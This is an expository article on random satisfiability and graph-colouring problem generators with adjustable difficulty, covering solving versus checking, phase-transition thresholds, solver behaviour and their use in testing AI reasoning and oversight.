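# Problem generators with adjustable hardness as tests of AI reasoning and oversight

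## Satisfiability, graph colouring, and the difference between solving and checking

A problem generator is a program that produces any number of puzzles of one kind, each with its answer. Some generators let the user adjust the difficulty. Computer scientists have long used generators to compare search programs, and AI evaluators now use them to test language models. The evaluators give a model puzzles that nobody has seen before, raise the difficulty step by step, and note where the model starts to get them wrong.

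The two main questions about such generators are whether they can measure where a model's reasoning fails and whether they can locate the point where checking fails. The second question concerns the overseer, meaning the person, model or program that decides whether to accept another system's answer. If an AI system produces answers that its users could not have found themselves, its usefulness depends on whether they can still tell a right answer from a wrong one.

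Both questions rest on an old distinction in computer science between solving a problem and checking a solution. Satisfiability and graph colouring are the standard examples.

### Satisfiability

A variable here is either true or false. A literal is a variable, such as x1, or the negation of one, such as ¬x1, which is true exactly when x1 is false. A clause joins literals with "or" (∨), so it is true if at least one of its literals is true. A formula in conjunctive normal form joins clauses with "and" (∧), so it is true only if every clause is true. Satisfiability, or SAT, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true.

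Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, a handbook chapter on the programs that solve SAT, give this formula with four variables and four clauses:

(x1 ∨ ¬x2) ∧ (x2 ∨ x3) ∧ (x2 ∨ ¬x4) ∧ (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4)

Four variables allow 2⁴ = 16 assignments, few enough to test one by one, but a little reasoning is quicker. The variable x2 is a good place to start because it appears in three of the four clauses.

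Suppose x2 is true. The second and third clauses then hold, and the first holds only if x1 is true. The last clause then reduces to ¬x3 ∨ x4, which fails only when x3 is true and x4 is false, so three assignments satisfy the formula. Now suppose x2 is false. The first clause holds, the second requires x3 to be true, and the third requires x4 to be false. The last clause then holds only if x1 is false, which gives one more assignment. The formula is therefore satisfiable, with four of the 16 possible assignments satisfying it.

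In all four satisfying assignments, x1 and x2 have the same value. Adding just two clauses, (x1 ∨ x2) and (¬x1 ∨ ¬x2), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because together they require x1 and x2 to differ.

### Graph colouring

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some pairs of them. Colouring a graph with k colours means giving each vertex one of the colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

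Five vertices A, B, C, D and E form a ring with edges A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E and E–A, and two more edges, A–C and A–D, cross the ring. Can the vertices be painted with three colours so that every edge joins two different colours? A, C and D all touch one another, so they need three different colours, say red for A, green for C and blue for D. B touches A and C, so it must be blue. E touches A and D, so it must be green. This colouring works, so the answer is yes. The colours of A, C and D determine the other two, so only six of the 3⁵ = 243 ways to paint the vertices are valid, one for each way of assigning the three colours to A, C and D.

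Adding the edge B–D makes three colours insufficient, because B and D both have to be blue. The reason is easy to see in this graph, since A, B, C and D now all touch one another and so need four colours. Larger graphs may need a fourth colour without containing any such group. The Grötzsch graph, with 11 vertices, cannot be coloured with three colours even though no three of its vertices all touch one another.

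Colouring translates directly into satisfiability. For the five-vertex graph with seven edges, the translation uses 15 variables, one for each pair of vertex and colour ("A is red", "A is green" and so on). Five clauses require each vertex to have at least one colour. Another 21, one for each pair of edge and colour, stop the two ends of an edge from sharing a colour. The 26 clauses have a satisfying assignment exactly when the graph has a three-colouring.

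### A short proof of "yes", and no known short proof of "no"

One satisfying assignment is enough to prove that the first formula is satisfiable. Checking it means going through the clauses once and finding a true literal in each. A solution that proves the answer is "yes" is called a witness. For graph colouring, the witness is the colouring itself.

The work of checking an assignment grows slowly with the size of the formula. For a formula with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses of three literals each, an overseer given an assignment has to look up at most 3,600 literals, while trying every assignment would mean testing 2³⁰⁰ of them, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros.

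A yes/no problem belongs to NP if there is a procedure that takes an instance and a proposed witness and checks the witness in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the instance's length. The answer to an instance must be "yes" exactly when some witness passes the check, and the witness's length must also be at most a fixed power of the instance's length. The definition does not specify how to find a witness. P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time without being given a witness. Whether P equals NP is an open question.

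A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, much as colouring was translated into clauses above. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that satisfiability is NP-complete, even in the restricted form 3-SAT, where each clause has three literals. Colouring a graph with three colours is also NP-complete. A fast method for either problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in NP. Colouring with two colours is easy, because a simple sweep through the graph either colours it or finds a ring with an odd number of vertices, which cannot be coloured with only two colours.

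A "no" answer requires showing that every assignment fails, and an overseer who hears only "there is no solution" has nothing to check. Sometimes a short argument exists, as with the clash between x1 and x2 above, but nobody knows a proof method that gives short proofs for all unsatisfiable formulas. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short witnesses. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is one of them, since a satisfying assignment shows that the answer is "no". If every unsatisfiable formula also had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect that they differ, though nobody has proved it.

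This contrast is useful to an evaluator. Two formulas of the same size and from the same source can look alike, but a model's correct answer to one can come with a satisfying assignment that is easy to check, while its correct answer to the other may need an extremely long proof.

NP-completeness is also a statement about the worst case. Many large formulas are easy to solve, including many that come from practical problems, so a test-maker needs to know which ones are hard. In randomly generated formulas, a single number, the ratio of clauses to variables, governs both how likely a solution is to exist and how long the search takes.

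### How a solver searches

A solver is a conventional program that decides satisfiability or a similar problem by search. The classic method is DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed it in the early 1960s. It guesses a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backs up when it hits a contradiction. If all literals of a clause but one are false, and the last has no value yet, that last literal must be true. DPLL works out what follows from a guess by applying this rule until it yields nothing more, which is called unit propagation.

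On the formula of Marques-Silva and colleagues, a run that starts with x1 goes as follows.

| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 = true | a guess |
| 2 | x2 = false | a guess |
| 3 | x3 = true | the clause (x2 ∨ x3) has only x3 left |
| 4 | x4 = false | the clause (x2 ∨ ¬x4) has only ¬x4 left |
| 5 | conflict | all literals of (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) are false |
| 6 | x2 = true | the solver undoes steps 2 to 4 and tries the other value |
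| 7 | x3 = true | a guess |
| 8 | x4 = true | the clause (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4) has only x4 left |

Every clause now holds, and the solver returns the assignment in which all four variables are true. Step 5 is a conflict, which means that the values assigned so far make some clause false. Researchers use the number of conflicts in a run, called the conflict count, to measure how hard an instance is for that solver. The count depends on the solver's choices as well as the instance. If the solver had begun with x2 = true, it would have reached a solution without any conflict.

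On an unsatisfiable formula, the solver has to rule out every branch, so no lucky guess can end the search early. With the two extra clauses from above, guessing x1 = true leads to x2 = false and then to the same conflict as before. If x1 = false, one clause requires x2 to be false and another requires it to be true. After these two conflicts, the solver can answer "no", having ruled out all 16 assignments without listing them.

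Modern solvers also learn new clauses from conflicts, a method called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). After a conflict, the solver traces back which earlier choices caused it. In the run above, the false clause was (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x4). The value of x4 came from (x2 ∨ ¬x4), and merging the two clauses while dropping x4 gives (¬x1 ∨ ¬x3 ∨ x2). The value of x3 came from (x2 ∨ x3), and merging again, this time dropping x3, gives the learned clause (¬x1 ∨ x2). It means that x1 = true and x2 = false can never go together, whatever the values of the other variables.

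The solver adds the learned clause to the formula. The clause follows from existing ones, so it removes no solutions, and it keeps the search from repeating the same mistake on another branch. The solver also uses it to determine how far to back up. In a big formula, there may be dozens of guesses between x1 and x2 that had no part in the conflict. A CDCL solver jumps back over all of them to x1, where the new clause forces x2 to be true. Plain DPLL would try the alternatives one by one. Marques-Silva and colleagues credit these techniques with much of the success of SAT solvers since the mid-1990s, in fields including hardware checking, planning and cryptography.

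### Generators and seeds

A generator is a program that takes parameters and a random seed and returns an instance and its answer. The parameters set properties such as the number of variables and clauses, and the seed is a number that fixes every random choice the program makes. Others can repeat a test exactly because the same parameters and seed produce the same instance on another machine. Changing the seed gives a new instance.

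Several collections of reasoning tasks for language models now work this way. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of more than 100 generators, with programs that check the answers, on subjects from algebra to common games. *ArgGYM* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning with arguments that other arguments can defeat, defines each instance as a function of the task, a configuration, two ordering rules and a seed. Its generator builds a candidate, a second program computes the answer, and the generator discards candidates that do not involve the reasoning the task calls for.

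The March 2026 paper *Reasoning Core* (2026) describes a suite of generators, each with a "difficulty knob", a single number that changes quantities such as proof depth or the number of variables. By August the suite had 50 generators, and a second paper, also titled *Reasoning Core* (2026), describes added diagnostics to catch faults such as puzzles that a model can solve by a shortcut. Turning up a difficulty knob makes a problem bigger or more intricate, but whether it also makes the problem harder has to be measured. *ArgGYM* states that its 15 configurations represent growing structural richness, not calibrated difficulty. Satisfiability and graph colouring have an advantage here, because researchers have spent decades measuring how the computation needed to solve them changes with the parameters.

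### Why fixed tests no longer suffice

Most well-known reasoning tests are fixed lists of questions. Once a list is public, its questions, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data of later models. This is called contamination, and it can turn a test of reasoning into a test of memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from task contamination, a milder problem in which a model has had a great deal of practice on the same type of question. In the paper's example, a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may complete the next by habit.

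Fresh instances deal with the first problem but not the second, since a developer can train a model on a generator's output as easily as an evaluator can test with it. They can still reveal memorisation. *VeRA* (2026), a method that turns existing test questions into small programs, compares a model's accuracy on the original question with its accuracy on new versions with different numbers, names or wording. A model that does well on the original but badly on the variants has probably not learned how to solve the problem.

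Fixed tests have a second weakness, which grows as models improve: they can't measure ability beyond their hardest question. By late 2026, models were doing original research on satisfiability itself. In October, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 assumption that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. According to the China Science Daily news article *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026), AI companies had by then used their models to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. A test written in advance is unlikely to find the limits of such systems, but an evaluator with a generator can keep generating larger problems.

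The generators are still useful despite the refutation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the refutation's parameters that the new algorithm tries every assignment on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory.

Human overseers also had some trouble with it. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, confirmed the result. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two people who proposed the hypothesis, joined the outside team that examined the proof and, 许 reports, called the first version OpenAI sent completely unreadable. The team wrote a clearer version before publication, and OpenAI's researchers planned a working group to produce a proof that people can read from beginning to end.

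## Random satisfiability and its peak in solving cost

Random k-SAT is the best-studied generator with a difficulty setting. The user chooses the number of variables n, the number of clauses m and the number of literals per clause k, which is usually three. The random seed determines which literals appear in each clause.

### Drawing a formula

To draw a random 3-SAT formula, the program repeats these steps m times:

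1. Pick three different variables, with every set of three equally likely.
2. Toss a fair coin for each variable, and negate the variable if the coin lands tails.
3. Join the three literals with "or" and add the clause to the formula.

With ten variables, the generator might pick x2, x5 and x9 in the first round and toss tails, heads, heads, which gives the clause (¬x2 ∨ x5 ∨ x9). There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten variables and eight ways to set their signs, so 960 different clauses are possible.

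The clause density is the ratio α = m/n. Each variable appears in 3α clauses on average, whatever the value of n.

Generators differ in small ways that matter for small formulas. *The complexity threshold of random 3-SAT* allows the same clause to come up twice, while Achlioptas and Vorobyev (2026), in *The random k-SAT threshold is at most the survey propagation prediction*, draw clauses without repeats. Repeats hardly ever occur with 300 variables, but a formula with ten variables and 55 clauses has about 1.5 repeated pairs on average. Mathematicians often simplify further and draw each literal independently, so a variable can occur twice in one clause. Gamarnik (2026), in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas*, shows that this does not move the threshold for large n, but with ten variables, 28% of clauses would contain a repeated variable.

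### The expected number of solutions

A short calculation shows that formulas with too many clauses almost never have a solution. Take any one assignment. It makes a random clause false only if all three literals come out false, which has probability 1/8. The clauses are independent, so the assignment satisfies all m of them with probability (7/8)^m. There are 2^n assignments, so the expected number of solutions is

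E = 2^n (7/8)^m = (2 · (7/8)^α)^n.

Every satisfiable formula has at least one solution, so the probability that a formula is satisfiable is at most E, the average number of solutions. E shrinks to zero exponentially as n grows if 2 · (7/8)^α is less than 1, which happens when the density α is greater than ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. Above that density, almost all large formulas are unsatisfiable. Mathematicians call this a first-moment bound because it uses only the average.

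The bound is not tight. At a density of 4.5 with 1,000 variables, E is about 10⁴⁰, yet nearly every such formula has no solution. The average stays high because a few formulas have enormous numbers of solutions. A formula with one solution usually has a great many. For example, if 50 variables can each take either value without making any clause false, the formula has at least 2⁵⁰ solutions.

### The threshold near 4.267

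Physicists got a better estimate by treating a formula like a disordered magnet, in which each violated clause adds one unit of energy. Their cavity method calculates the effect of adding one variable to a very large system. Panchenko (2026) reports in *The satisfiability threshold for random K-SAT and the zero-temperature Mézard-Parisi formula* that they estimated how many clusters of solutions survive as clauses are added, which put the 3-SAT threshold at about 4.267 clauses per variable. The method is not a proof. The table compares its predictions, as Achlioptas and Vorobyev computed them, with the first-moment bound. The value for k = 2 has been proved.

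| Literals per clause (k) | First-moment bound | Threshold, predicted or proved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.41 | 1 (proved) |
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.932 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.117 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 43.37 |
| 7 | 88.38 | 87.785 |

Chvátal and Reed, and independently Goerdt, proved the result for 2-SAT in 1992. A clause (a ∨ b) is equivalent to two implications: if a is false then b is true, and if b is false then a is true. So m clauses give 2m implications among the 2n literals, and making one literal true forces α = m/n others on average. Chains of implications soon end if α is below 1, but if α is above 1 they can spread through much of the formula. In a large formula, some chain then almost certainly leads from a literal to its negation and back, which is a contradiction.

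Random 2-SAT therefore has a sharp threshold, but a threshold alone does not make a problem hard. Following the implications solves any 2-SAT formula, at any density, in time proportional to its length.

### Easy, hard, easy

In 1991 Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor published *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, a study of several NP-complete problems, including graph colouring. Most random instances were easy for their search programs, and the hard ones clustered around a critical value of some parameter. A year later, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque ran a DPLL solver on random 3-SAT formulas with up to 50 variables and counted its recursive calls. The count was low for formulas with few clauses per variable, peaked at a ratio of about 4.3 and then fell. *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction* cites their experiments and those of two other groups as strong evidence for a threshold near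 the same ratio.

The way DPLL works explains the shape of the curve. When there are few clauses, a formula has many solutions, and most guesses still leave at least one reachable. When there are many clauses, each guess forces the values of many other variables, so every branch reaches a contradiction after only a few guesses. Near the threshold, there are few solutions or none, but the solver still has to guess many variables before a branch fails.

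Formulas well above the threshold are easy only relative to those at the peak. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that when DPLL runs on an unsatisfiable formula, it produces a proof, in a system called resolution, that the formula has no solution. The solver therefore needs at least as much time as it takes to write down the shortest such proof. Adding clauses shortens these proofs, but at any fixed density above the threshold their length still grows exponentially with n.

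Modern clause-learning solvers show the same peak. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) found that the mean running time of one such solver, MiniSAT, spikes near the threshold.

### Why small formulas cross over later

The threshold describes what happens as the number of variables, n, goes to infinity. With 20 variables, the share of satisfiable formulas falls gradually over a wide range of densities. The fall gets steeper and its midpoint moves as n grows.

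Kirkpatrick and Selman studied the steepening in 1994 with finite-size scaling, a technique that physicists use to infer the behaviour of an infinite system from small samples. Suppose that the width of the transition shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν) for some constant ν. Then, if the share of satisfiable formulas is plotted against

y = n^(1/ν) (α − α_c) / α_c

and not against α, the curves for all n should coincide. The experimenter adjusts the threshold α_c and the exponent ν until they do. For 3-SAT, Kirkpatrick and Selman obtained a threshold of 4.17 and an exponent of about 1.5. With that exponent, a formula with eight times as many variables would have a transition only a quarter as wide.

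This fit does not hold as n grows. In 2002 Wilson proved that the width cannot shrink faster than n^(−1/2), which requires ν to be at least 2. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (2017) points out that such results invalidated the scalings behind many earlier estimates. Curves for small n can line up well even under a scaling that fails for large formulas.

The midpoint matters more to an evaluator. Crawford and Auton, in *Experimental Results on the Crossover Point in Satisfiability Problems*, defined the crossover point as the point at which half of the random formulas are satisfiable. They found that the number of clauses there was a linear function of the number of variables. Crawford and Auton (1996), in *Experimental results on the crossover point in random 3-SAT*, followed this up with the most extensive experiments to that date. Mu and Hoos, in *Empirical Complexity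 of Random 3-SAT*, give the formula that came out of this work, which adds a correction for small n:

m = 4.258n + 58.26n^(−2/3).

For n = 20, the first term is 85.16 and the second is 58.26 × 0.1357 = 7.91. The crossover is therefore at about 93 clauses, or 4.65 per variable. The table gives the crossover for other sizes, along with the number of clauses at the predicted threshold.

| Variables | Clauses at the crossover | Density at the crossover | Clauses at density 4.267 |
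|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55.1 | 5.51 | 42.7 |
| 20 | 93.1 | 4.65 | 85.3 |
| 50 | 217.2 | 4.34 | 213.4 |
| 100 | 428.5 | 4.29 | 426.7 |
| 300 | 1,278.7 | 4.26 | 1,280.1 |

The correction is negligible at 100 variables but large at ten, where the first-moment calculation suggests that the formula gives too many clauses. With 55 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 0.66. If half of the instances were satisfiable, those would average only 1.3 solutions each, which looks too few. The true crossover for ten variables is probably somewhat below 55 clauses, but still well above 43.

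An evaluator who sets the density to 4.267 for every size will find that most of the small formulas are satisfiable. Hazra and colleagues, for instance, marked the threshold at 4.267 in a study that gave language models formulas with at most ten variables. A test with small formulas needs the crossover for their size, the density at which half of them are satisfiable. It is easy to find by generating a few thousand formulas at each density and solving them all.

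The estimates still disagree slightly for large n. Crawford and Auton's formula tends to 4.258, while the cavity method gives 4.26675. Mu and Hoos count this conflict among the formula's weaknesses. The 2017 simulations used formulas with up to 375 variables and, for most sizes, several million samples. They gave an upper bound of 4.262, which is below the cavity method's value, but the bound holds only if a trend in the data continues for larger n. The practical difference is tiny, since 4.258 and 4.267 are less than three clauses apart for a formula with 300 variables.

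### What mathematicians have proved

Under the threshold conjecture, which Chvátal and Reed stated in 1992, the transition becomes arbitrarily narrow as n grows, and its location settles at a fixed density. Friedgut proved the narrowing in 1999. For each n, there is a critical density around which the probability of satisfiability drops from near one to near zero, and the width of this drop shrinks to zero as n grows. But Friedgut's theorem did not rule out that the critical density keeps drifting.

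Ding, Sly and Sun then proved the whole conjecture for every k above some unspecified constant, and showed that the threshold is exactly where the physicists had predicted. Achlioptas and Vorobyev note that the estimates for just one half of the proof, as written, require k to be at least 3,269, and nobody tests solvers on clauses that long.

The proof for every k from 3 upwards came in 2026. Carenini's *The Scaling Window of Random k-SAT* first tightened the known bound on the width of the transition. A second paper by Carenini tightened it much further, enough to meet a condition that Abbe and Montanari had shown guarantees that the location converges. An internal OpenAI model found another proof shortly afterwards. Gamarnik published an explanation of the OpenAI proof in November, partly to understand it, and describes the original as readable on a technical level but full of redundancies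 and unusual jargon that obscure the key ideas.

Adding random three-variable clauses one at a time eventually makes a formula unsatisfiable. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every satisfying assignment. A new clause eliminates all remaining solutions only if its three variables are all frozen and all three of its literals are false at the frozen values. When f of the n variables are frozen, the probability of this is (f/2n)³. If half the variables are frozen, the probability is 1/64, so the formula will survive at most about 64 more clauses on average.

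A formula therefore cannot stay satisfiable for long with many frozen variables. The proof uses this to bound how much the breaking point varies between runs. For 3-SAT, the standard deviation of the breaking point is at most of order n^(5/6) clauses. This is small compared with the total number of clauses, which is proportional to n, so the transition narrows as n grows.

To show that the critical density converges as n grows, the proof compares one large formula with two smaller ones. It splits the variables into two groups and redraws every clause so that all its variables come from the same group. This never makes the formula more likely to be satisfiable, so the critical density for the large formula is at least the lower of those for the two smaller ones, apart from a small error. Convergence follows from this bound and a limit on how far the critical density can fall when n increases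 by one.

The argument shows that a threshold exists, but not its value. For 3-SAT, mathematicians have bounded the value from above and below. Vorobyev (2026) lists some of the steps in *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold*. The upper bound fell from 5.191, given by the first-moment method, to 4.506 and then 4.4898, while analyses of algorithms that find solutions established a lower bound of 3.52. Vorobyev's upper bound of 4.268, with a proof checked in Lean, came in October 2026. A month later, Achlioptas and Vorobyev lowered it to 4.26678429403, which matches the physicists' prediction to about nine decimal places.

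This is still only an upper bound, so the threshold for 3-SAT could be slightly lower, as the simulations suggest. Panchenko describes the threshold exactly for every k, as the point where the solution of a certain optimisation problem stops being zero, but says it remains open whether the simpler formula behind 4.267 is exact for all k. Panchenko also proves that, at any fixed density above the threshold, even the best assignment for a large formula almost always violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses.

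### The backbone

Frozen variables may also explain why formulas near the threshold are hard to solve. If a solver sets a frozen variable to the wrong value early, no solution remains on that branch, but the solver may have to search a huge number of sub-branches to rule it out. The set of frozen variables is called the backbone. For an unsatisfiable formula, the backbone is the set of variables that take the same value in every assignment that violates the fewest clauses.

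Monasson, Zecchina, Kirkpatrick, Selman and Troyansky tested this idea in 1999 with a generator that moves smoothly from 2-SAT to 3-SAT. In their 2+p-SAT formulas, a fraction p of the clauses have three literals and the rest have two, so p = 0 gives 2-SAT, which is easy, and p = 1 gives 3-SAT.

Up to p of about 0.41, the two-literal clauses alone determine the threshold. A formula has (1 − p)α of them per variable, and they become unsatisfiable when that number reaches 1, so with p = 0.2 the threshold is at α = 1.25. In this range, the backbone grew gradually from nothing as the density passed the threshold, and the computation typically needed to solve formulas at the threshold grew in proportion to n. Above 0.41, the backbone appeared suddenly, already containing a sizeable share of the variables, and the computation needed grew exponentially.

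This is good evidence that a backbone that appears suddenly is associated with hard search, but it doesn't show that one causes the other. Random systems of equations modulo 2 with three variables per equation, known as XOR-SAT, have the same kind of sudden transition. Search programs solve them slowly, but the elimination method taught in school algebra solves them quickly by exploiting their structure, so a problem that is hard for search may be easy for another algorithm.

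### The peak depends on the solver

Coarfa and colleagues tested this in a study first published in 2000. They fixed the density and increased the number of variables, to see where the median running time changed from polynomial to exponential growth. Most earlier experiments had fixed the number of variables and varied the density. The study compared three programs that work in very different ways.

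| Program | Method | Density at which exponential growth began |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP | search with clause learning | about 3.8 |
| CPLEX | integer programming | about 3 |
| CUDD | diagrams that represent all solutions at once | between 0.1 and 0.5 |

All three changes came below the threshold, and CUDD's came at a density where formulas are almost trivial for the other two methods. The threshold depends only on whether the formulas have solutions, but the density at which solving becomes hard also depends on the method.

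Even at the threshold, running time grows at different rates for different kinds of solver. Local-search solvers start from a complete assignment and keep flipping variables to repair false clauses, so they can find a solution but never prove that none exists. *On the Empirical Time Complexity of Random 3-SAT at the Phase Transition*, the paper that goes with Mu and Hoos's slides, reports that the median running time of three such solvers grew only polynomially with n at the threshold. For three solvers that can also prove unsatisfiability, it grew exponentially, by about 3% per extra variable, doubling roughly every 20 variables. A satisfiable formula that is hard for one kind of solver may therefore be much easier for another.

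### Hard instances in easy regions

Most of these results describe the median formula at a given density, and individual formulas can differ greatly from it. Gent and Walsh (1994) generated 1,000 random 4-SAT formulas with 75 variables at each density from 0 to 16, in steps of 0.4, and plotted both the mean and the median number of branches a solver explored. Comparing the two is a simple way to spot outliers. If 999 formulas take ten branches each and one takes ten million, the median is ten but the mean is about 10,000.

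In another 1994 paper, *Easy Problems are Sometimes Hard*, Gent and Walsh reported that regions thought to be easy contain rare formulas that are orders of magnitude harder than the worst ones near the threshold. Some of these formulas were unsatisfiable, and some of those may have had short proofs that the solver failed to find. Other formulas had solutions, but an early wrong guess had left the solver with a hard unsatisfiable subproblem.

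For satisfiable formulas of this kind, much of the difficulty comes from the solver's choices. An evaluator can use density to choose a batch of easy or hard formulas, but should record each formula's conflict count, preferably over several runs with different random choices, before calling it easy or hard.

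## Graph colouring and other families with a hardness peak

Random graph colouring behaves much like random 3-SAT, with average degree, the average number of edges that meet at a vertex, in place of clause density. The generator takes a number of vertices n and an average degree c, and joins each pair of vertices with probability c/(n − 1). Each edge has two ends, so the graph has about cn/2 edges, or about 200 for 100 vertices with an average degree of 4. A three-colouring is easy to find when c is low and almost never exists when c is high.

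### Where three colours stop being enough

The first-moment calculation works here too. Take any way of painting the vertices with three colours. If the colours are equally common, the two ends of a random edge match with probability about 1/3, and if they are not, a match is more likely. The painting is therefore valid for all cn/2 edges with probability at most about (2/3)^(cn/2). There are 3^n paintings, so the expected number of valid ones is at most about

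E = 3^n (2/3)^(cn/2) = (3 · (2/3)^(c/2))^n.

The expected number of 3-colourings shrinks to zero as n grows if c is greater than 2 ln 3 / ln(3/2), or about 5.42. As with 3-SAT, this bound is too high because a few graphs with very many colourings dominate the average. *Phase Transitions in the Coloring of Random Graphs* (Zdeborová and Krząkała, 2007) lists the thresholds that the cavity method predicts.

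| Colours | First-moment bound on average degree | Predicted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.42 | 4.687 |
| 4 | 9.64 | 8.901 |
| 5 | 14.43 | 13.669 |
| 6 | 19.65 | 18.880 |

The proved bounds for three colours are further apart. Dubois and Mandler, in *On the non-3-colourability of random graphs*, showed that almost all large graphs with an average degree above 4.94 have no three-colouring. Researchers have also proved that a fast algorithm almost always finds a three-colouring up to an average degree of 4.03, so an evaluator who wants hard graphs should stay above that. Zakharov (2026), in *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability*, notes that the transition is known to be sharp, but that nobody has proved for a general number of colours that its location converges as n grows. The 2026 proofs resolved that question for k-SAT.

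The threshold depends on how the edges are distributed among the vertices as well as on the average degree. Zdeborová and Krząkała's calculations predict that large random regular graphs in which every vertex has degree 5 are three-colourable, although 5 is above the threshold of 4.687 for the usual generator. The usual generator spreads its edges unevenly. At an average degree of 4.7, about 15% of the vertices have at most two neighbours. A solver can always colour these vertices last, so whether the graph is three-colourable depends on the rest of it, which has a higher average degree.

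### The second peak

The median search effort needed to colour a random graph peaks near the threshold. In *The hardest constraint problems*, Hogg and Williams (1994) found that the very hardest graphs are concentrated at a lower average degree, where most graphs are easy but a few are extremely hard. Gent and Walsh reported the same pattern for satisfiability that year.

### Pairs of vertices that must match

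Variables in a formula can be frozen at one value, but no vertex can be frozen at one colour, because swapping red and green throughout a valid colouring gives another valid colouring. *Frozen development in graph coloring* (Culberson and Gent, 2001) therefore defines a pair of vertices as frozen if they have the same colour as each other in every valid colouring.

The five-vertex graph with the ring A–B–C–D–E and the extra edges A–C and A–D has two frozen pairs. B always has the same colour as D, and E always has the same colour as C. Merging each pair leaves a triangle, so the graph has only one colouring, apart from renaming the colours. Adding an edge between the two vertices of a frozen pair makes the graph uncolourable, as the edge B–D did.

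Culberson and Gent added edges to random graphs one at a time and merged all frozen pairs as they appeared. The merged graph shrank abruptly, with a single edge typically cutting its size by 28%. If the vertices that disappeared belonged to three equal groups, each group would contain about 9% of the graph, and the next random edge would fall inside one of the groups with probability about 2.6%. The graph would then remain colourable for only about 38 more edges on average, however large it was.

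Sudden freezing accompanies hard search in colouring, as it does in satisfiability. Culberson and Gent found that search effort at the threshold grew exponentially with the number of vertices, whether they used a specialised colouring program, translated the graphs into SAT, or combined the two methods. They also found that the smallest uncolourable part of a threshold graph grows with the graph, so a solver can't usually prove the graph uncolourable from a small part of it.

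Zdeborová and Krząkała attribute the difficulty to a related kind of freezing. Near the threshold, a graph's colourings fall into clusters of similar colourings, cut off from one another. For three colours, the clusters form at an average degree of 4, but a sizeable share of the vertices becomes frozen, with a fixed colour within each of the main clusters, only at about 4.66. They argue that this freezing is a better candidate for the onset of hardness than the clustering, because clusters without frozen vertices do not necessarily stop an algorithm from finding a colouring.

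### One scale for many families

Clause density and average degree are not comparable, even after one problem is translated into the other. A random graph with 100 vertices at the three-colouring threshold has about 234 edges. Translating it into SAT gives 300 variables and 802 clauses, a density of only 2.7, yet the instance is at the hardness peak for colouring. The threshold for random 3-SAT does not apply to it because most of its clauses have two literals.

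Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (1996), in *The Constrainedness of Search*, proposed a measure that applies to any family. Let N be the number of bits needed to write down one candidate solution, and let ⟨Sol⟩ be the expected number of solutions at given settings of the generator. The constrainedness is

κ = 1 − log₂⟨Sol⟩ / N.

κ is 0 if every candidate is a solution and 1 if the expected number of solutions is one. Gent and colleagues conjectured that the change from solvable to unsolvable happens near κ = 1.

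For 3-SAT, a candidate takes n bits, one per variable, and log₂⟨Sol⟩ is n − αn log₂(8/7), so κ = α log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.193α. At the threshold, α = 4.267 and κ is 0.82. For three-colouring, a candidate takes n log₂ 3 bits, and the same calculation gives κ ≈ 0.185c, which is 0.86 at the threshold of c = 4.687. In both families, κ is the parameter (α or c) divided by its first-moment bound, which at the thresholds is 4.267/5.19 for 3-SAT and 4.687/5.42 for three-colouring.

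The table gives κ at the threshold for several families. The values for the travelling salesman problem and number partitioning come from Gent and colleagues, and the others follow from the thresholds.

| Family | Parameter at the threshold | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-SAT | 1 clause per variable | 0.42 |
| Travelling salesman (is there a tour shorter than d?) | depends on d and the number of cities | 0.75 |
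| 3-SAT | 4.267 clauses per variable | 0.82 |
| Three-colouring | average degree 4.687 | 0.86 |
| Four-colouring | average degree 8.901 | 0.92 |
| 3-XOR-SAT | 0.918 equations per variable | 0.92 |
| Number partitioning (two groups with equal sums) | 0.96 bits per number, for each number in the list | 0.96 |

For number partitioning, κ is log₂(L)/n, where n is the number of numbers and L is the largest value allowed. With 20 numbers, the threshold is at an L of about 2^19.2, or 600,000. Gent and colleagues tested the measure on the travelling salesman problem, generating 1,000 random problems for each of several sizes up to 48 cities. At every size except the smallest, six cities, about 45% of the problems had a short enough tour when κ was 0.75.

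So κ is useful for estimating roughly where a new generator's threshold lies before running any experiments, but much less useful as a measure of difficulty. Four-colouring and 3-XOR-SAT have the same κ at their thresholds, yet Gaussian elimination solves the XOR equations quickly, and no comparably fast method is known for four-colouring. The value of κ also depends on how the problem is encoded. If a candidate colouring takes three bits per vertex, one for each colour, κ at the three-colouring threshold is 0.93 instead of 0.86 for the same graphs.

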